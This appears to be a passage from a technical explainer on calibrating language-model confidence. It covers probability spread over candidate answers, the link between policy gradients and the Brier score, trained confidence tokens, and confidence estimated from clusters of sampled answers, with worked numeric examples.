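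Reserving probability for unlisted answers seems to improve calibration. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025), the model lists every answer it considers possible, adds "None of the above" for open questions, and assigns probabilities that must total 1. If they don't, the reward is −1; if they do, the model receives the RLCR reward for its top answer. After this training, Qwen3-4B had an ECE of 0.093 on open questions, compared with 0.254 when it stated one confidence and 0.153 when it gave two guesses. Accuracy was about 34% in all three cases. On multiple-choice questions, the corresponding ECEs were 0.180, 0.318 and 0.261.

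### Direct scoring against reinforcement learning

The softmax loss needs none of this sampling. When the options and the right one are known, it computes the exact gradient for every candidate at once. Reinforcement learning can reach the same goal, but with more noise. Antunes and colleagues give a short proof for the Brier score. Suppose a model samples option k with probability p_k and receives the reward t_k − p_k, where t_k is again 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. A basic policy gradient multiplies the reward by the gradient of the sampled option's log probability. Weighting that gradient by p_k turns it into the gradient of p_k itself, so the average update is

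$$\sum_k (t_k - p_k)\,\nabla p_k = -\frac{\nabla B}{2}, \qquad B = \sum_k (p_k - t_k)^2,$$

which is exactly half the step that would reduce the Brier score directly.

For example, suppose three options have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the second is correct. The update to the correct option's score is 0.18 if the model samples the first option, 0.49 if it samples the second, and 0.03 if it samples the third. Weighted by the options' probabilities, these updates average 0.258, which is the update that direct training on half the Brier score gives every time.

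Sampling is unavoidable when the only feedback is a grade for the chosen answer. If an office sends a document to the wrong department, it learns that the choice was wrong but not which department was right. Written reasoning also requires sampling, even when the reference answer is known, because there are too many possible lines of reasoning to score them all.

The confidence is a different matter. Once the answer has a grade, the squared error of every possible confidence is known, so there is no need to sample a number and wait for its reward. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, use this to split the training. Reinforcement learning improves the answer, while the confidence comes from two reserved tokens, H and L:

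$$c = \frac{P(H)}{P(H) + P(L)}.$$

This is the normalised confidence over a candidate set of two. A squared-error loss trains it directly, with a target that mixes the answer's grade with the average grade of all attempts at the question. The confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, rather than being limited to a handful of written numbers. Fan and colleagues report better accuracy and calibration than with RLCR on maths and programming, but the method needs access to token probabilities.

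### Confidence from groups of sampled answers

A developer can also measure confidence without training the model to state it. Jin and colleagues did this on open questions by sampling many responses and grouping them by meaning. If 35 of 50 responses mean "Paris", 10 mean "Rome" and 5 mean "Berlin", the answer is Paris with a confidence of 0.70. Grouping adds up the probabilities of all the wordings of an answer, as Jiang and colleagues did with paraphrases, but doesn't require a list of wordings in advance.

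*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 650 tests of this kind on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two maths datasets and two sets of factual questions. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and size made little difference. Instruction-tuned models were often overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, the base model and a version with supervised fine-tuning were both better calibrated than a version then trained with DPO.

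Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation starts from the training loss. Suppose a base model gives its top answer 70% on a large group of questions, but that answer is right on only 60% of them. Lowering the probability of every wording of that answer would then reduce the loss. With two possible answers, lowering the top answer's total probability to 60% reduces the average loss from 0.696 to 0.673. They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would reduce the loss. They then assume that ordinary training finds the adjustments that are easy to learn, an assumption with only partial theoretical support.

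An adjustment is easy only if the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it writes the first word. That is plausible for the capital of France, but not for a long calculation, where the model has to work through the steps to get the result. As expected from the theory, base models lost their calibration on maths when they reasoned in writing. They became underconfident. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was often much lower than its accuracy.

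Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the explanation more directly by training small adapters to predict a model's answer distribution from the question alone. On school maths, the models whose distributions were easier to predict were also better calibrated. This test needs no answer key, so a developer could use it to judge whether sampled frequencies are likely to be reliable on new questions.

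The method's main drawback is that it needs many responses per question. With 50 responses, an estimate of a true share of 0.70 still has a standard error of about 0.06, and halving that error would take 200 responses.
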